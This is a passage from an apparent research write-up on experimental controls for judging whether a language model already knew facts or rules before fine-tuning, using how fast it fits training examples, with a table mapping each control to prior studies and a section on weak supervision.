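Even with every control in place, a model may fit examples quickly because they follow a new rule that is easy to learn. Suppose the correct answer to every question is the question's last word in capital letters. The base model may never have seen this task, but it can already copy words and write capitals, so it could learn the rule from a few examples. The shuffled-answer control would not detect this, because the answers depend on the questions, and neither would rewording, because the rule works for any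 wording.

Donoway and colleagues explain why so few examples can be enough. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, one well-chosen yes-or-no example can eliminate half of them, and ten such examples leave a single rule. If the first example conflicts with all but one of the rules, one is enough. Fitting speed depends on which rules the model assigns probability to, and how much. Pretraining may have taught the model the right rule, or only parts from which it can easily assemble the rule.

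*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* defines elicitation by what the base model could already do, whatever the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own. If reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point, it may only make existing behaviours more likely, although people often associate it with discovering new ones.

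A more direct test is to sample many answers from the base model with several prompts before fine-tuning. If it sometimes follows the capital-letter rule when the prompt doesn't state it, the model could already produce the behaviour. But if the prompt has to state the rule, it supplies part of what fine-tuning would have taught, and whether the model "already knew" the rule depends on how much help from the prompt we allow.

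Fast fitting is less ambiguous evidence of prior knowledge when the facts are arbitrary. No general rule gives a person's birthplace, and picking one of 200 equally common cities takes 7.6 bits of information, which must come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning examples. But some facts can be partly guessed. A place with an Italian-sounding name is more likely to be in Italy, so the model may fit that answer faster even if it has never read about the place.

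Slow fitting is ambiguous too, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer. Zucchet and colleagues' models needed many training steps to correct their overconfidence about unfamiliar people. An unknown fact may therefore take longer to fit than it would if the model were unsure. Researchers could split the unknown facts into groups by the base model's confidence in its wrong answers and compare how fast each group fits.

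### How well established the procedure is

Donoway and colleagues come closest to using these controls together. They measure fitting speed, advise scoring only answer tokens, and include a random-label control and a skill taught in advance. Their preview covers arithmetic and reasoning tasks and models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, but it doesn't describe matching on answer length and frequency or testing on reworded questions.

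Most of the individual steps have support from at least one experiment. Their use together to judge prior knowledge is an inference from separate studies:

| Step | Where researchers have used it | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Speed measure | Exact match by Gekhman and colleagues, description length by Donoway and colleagues | Which measure best separates known from unknown |
| Format first | Wang and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues, to limit forgetting | That it makes comparisons of speed fairer |
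| Content tokens only | Zucchet and colleagues, in invented biographies | That it works for long, varied answers |
| Matching | Gekhman and colleagues, by question type | How much answer length and frequency matter for real facts |
| Shuffled answers | Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and Donoway and colleagues | Shuffling within question types and subtracting the fall |
| Reworded questions | Zucchet and colleagues | How much rewording changes the gap for real facts |
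| Taught or withheld facts | Zucchet and colleagues, with a comparable test of a skill by Donoway and colleagues | Using them to validate the whole procedure |

Not every experiment needs every step. When answers are a few words long and scored by exact match, the format can explain little of the gap, so matching and rewording matter more than separating surface tokens from content tokens. When answers are long and scored by their loss, scoring content tokens separately comes first, because otherwise the other controls would apply mostly to the template.

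The procedure could also be useful for weak supervision, where a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, including the mistakes. If the strong model fits the correct labels before the mistaken ones, one might infer prior knowledge of the right answers. In a yes-or-no task, format can't explain the difference, because correct and mistaken labels have the same format.

A model can fit correct labels first without any prior knowledge. Chatterjee's small image network did so when he shuffled some of its labels, because the correctly labelled images had patterns in common. A useful control would be to use the same weak labels to train a model that has had no pretraining. Fitting correct labels first would suggest prior knowledge only if the pretrained model favoured them more strongly than this control did.

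The weak model's mistakes may also cluster on hard questions or lean towards one label, such as "yes". The questions it labels correctly and those it mislabels should therefore be matched on label and difficulty. People or a third model should rate the difficulty, because the weak model's own errors determine which group a question belongs to.
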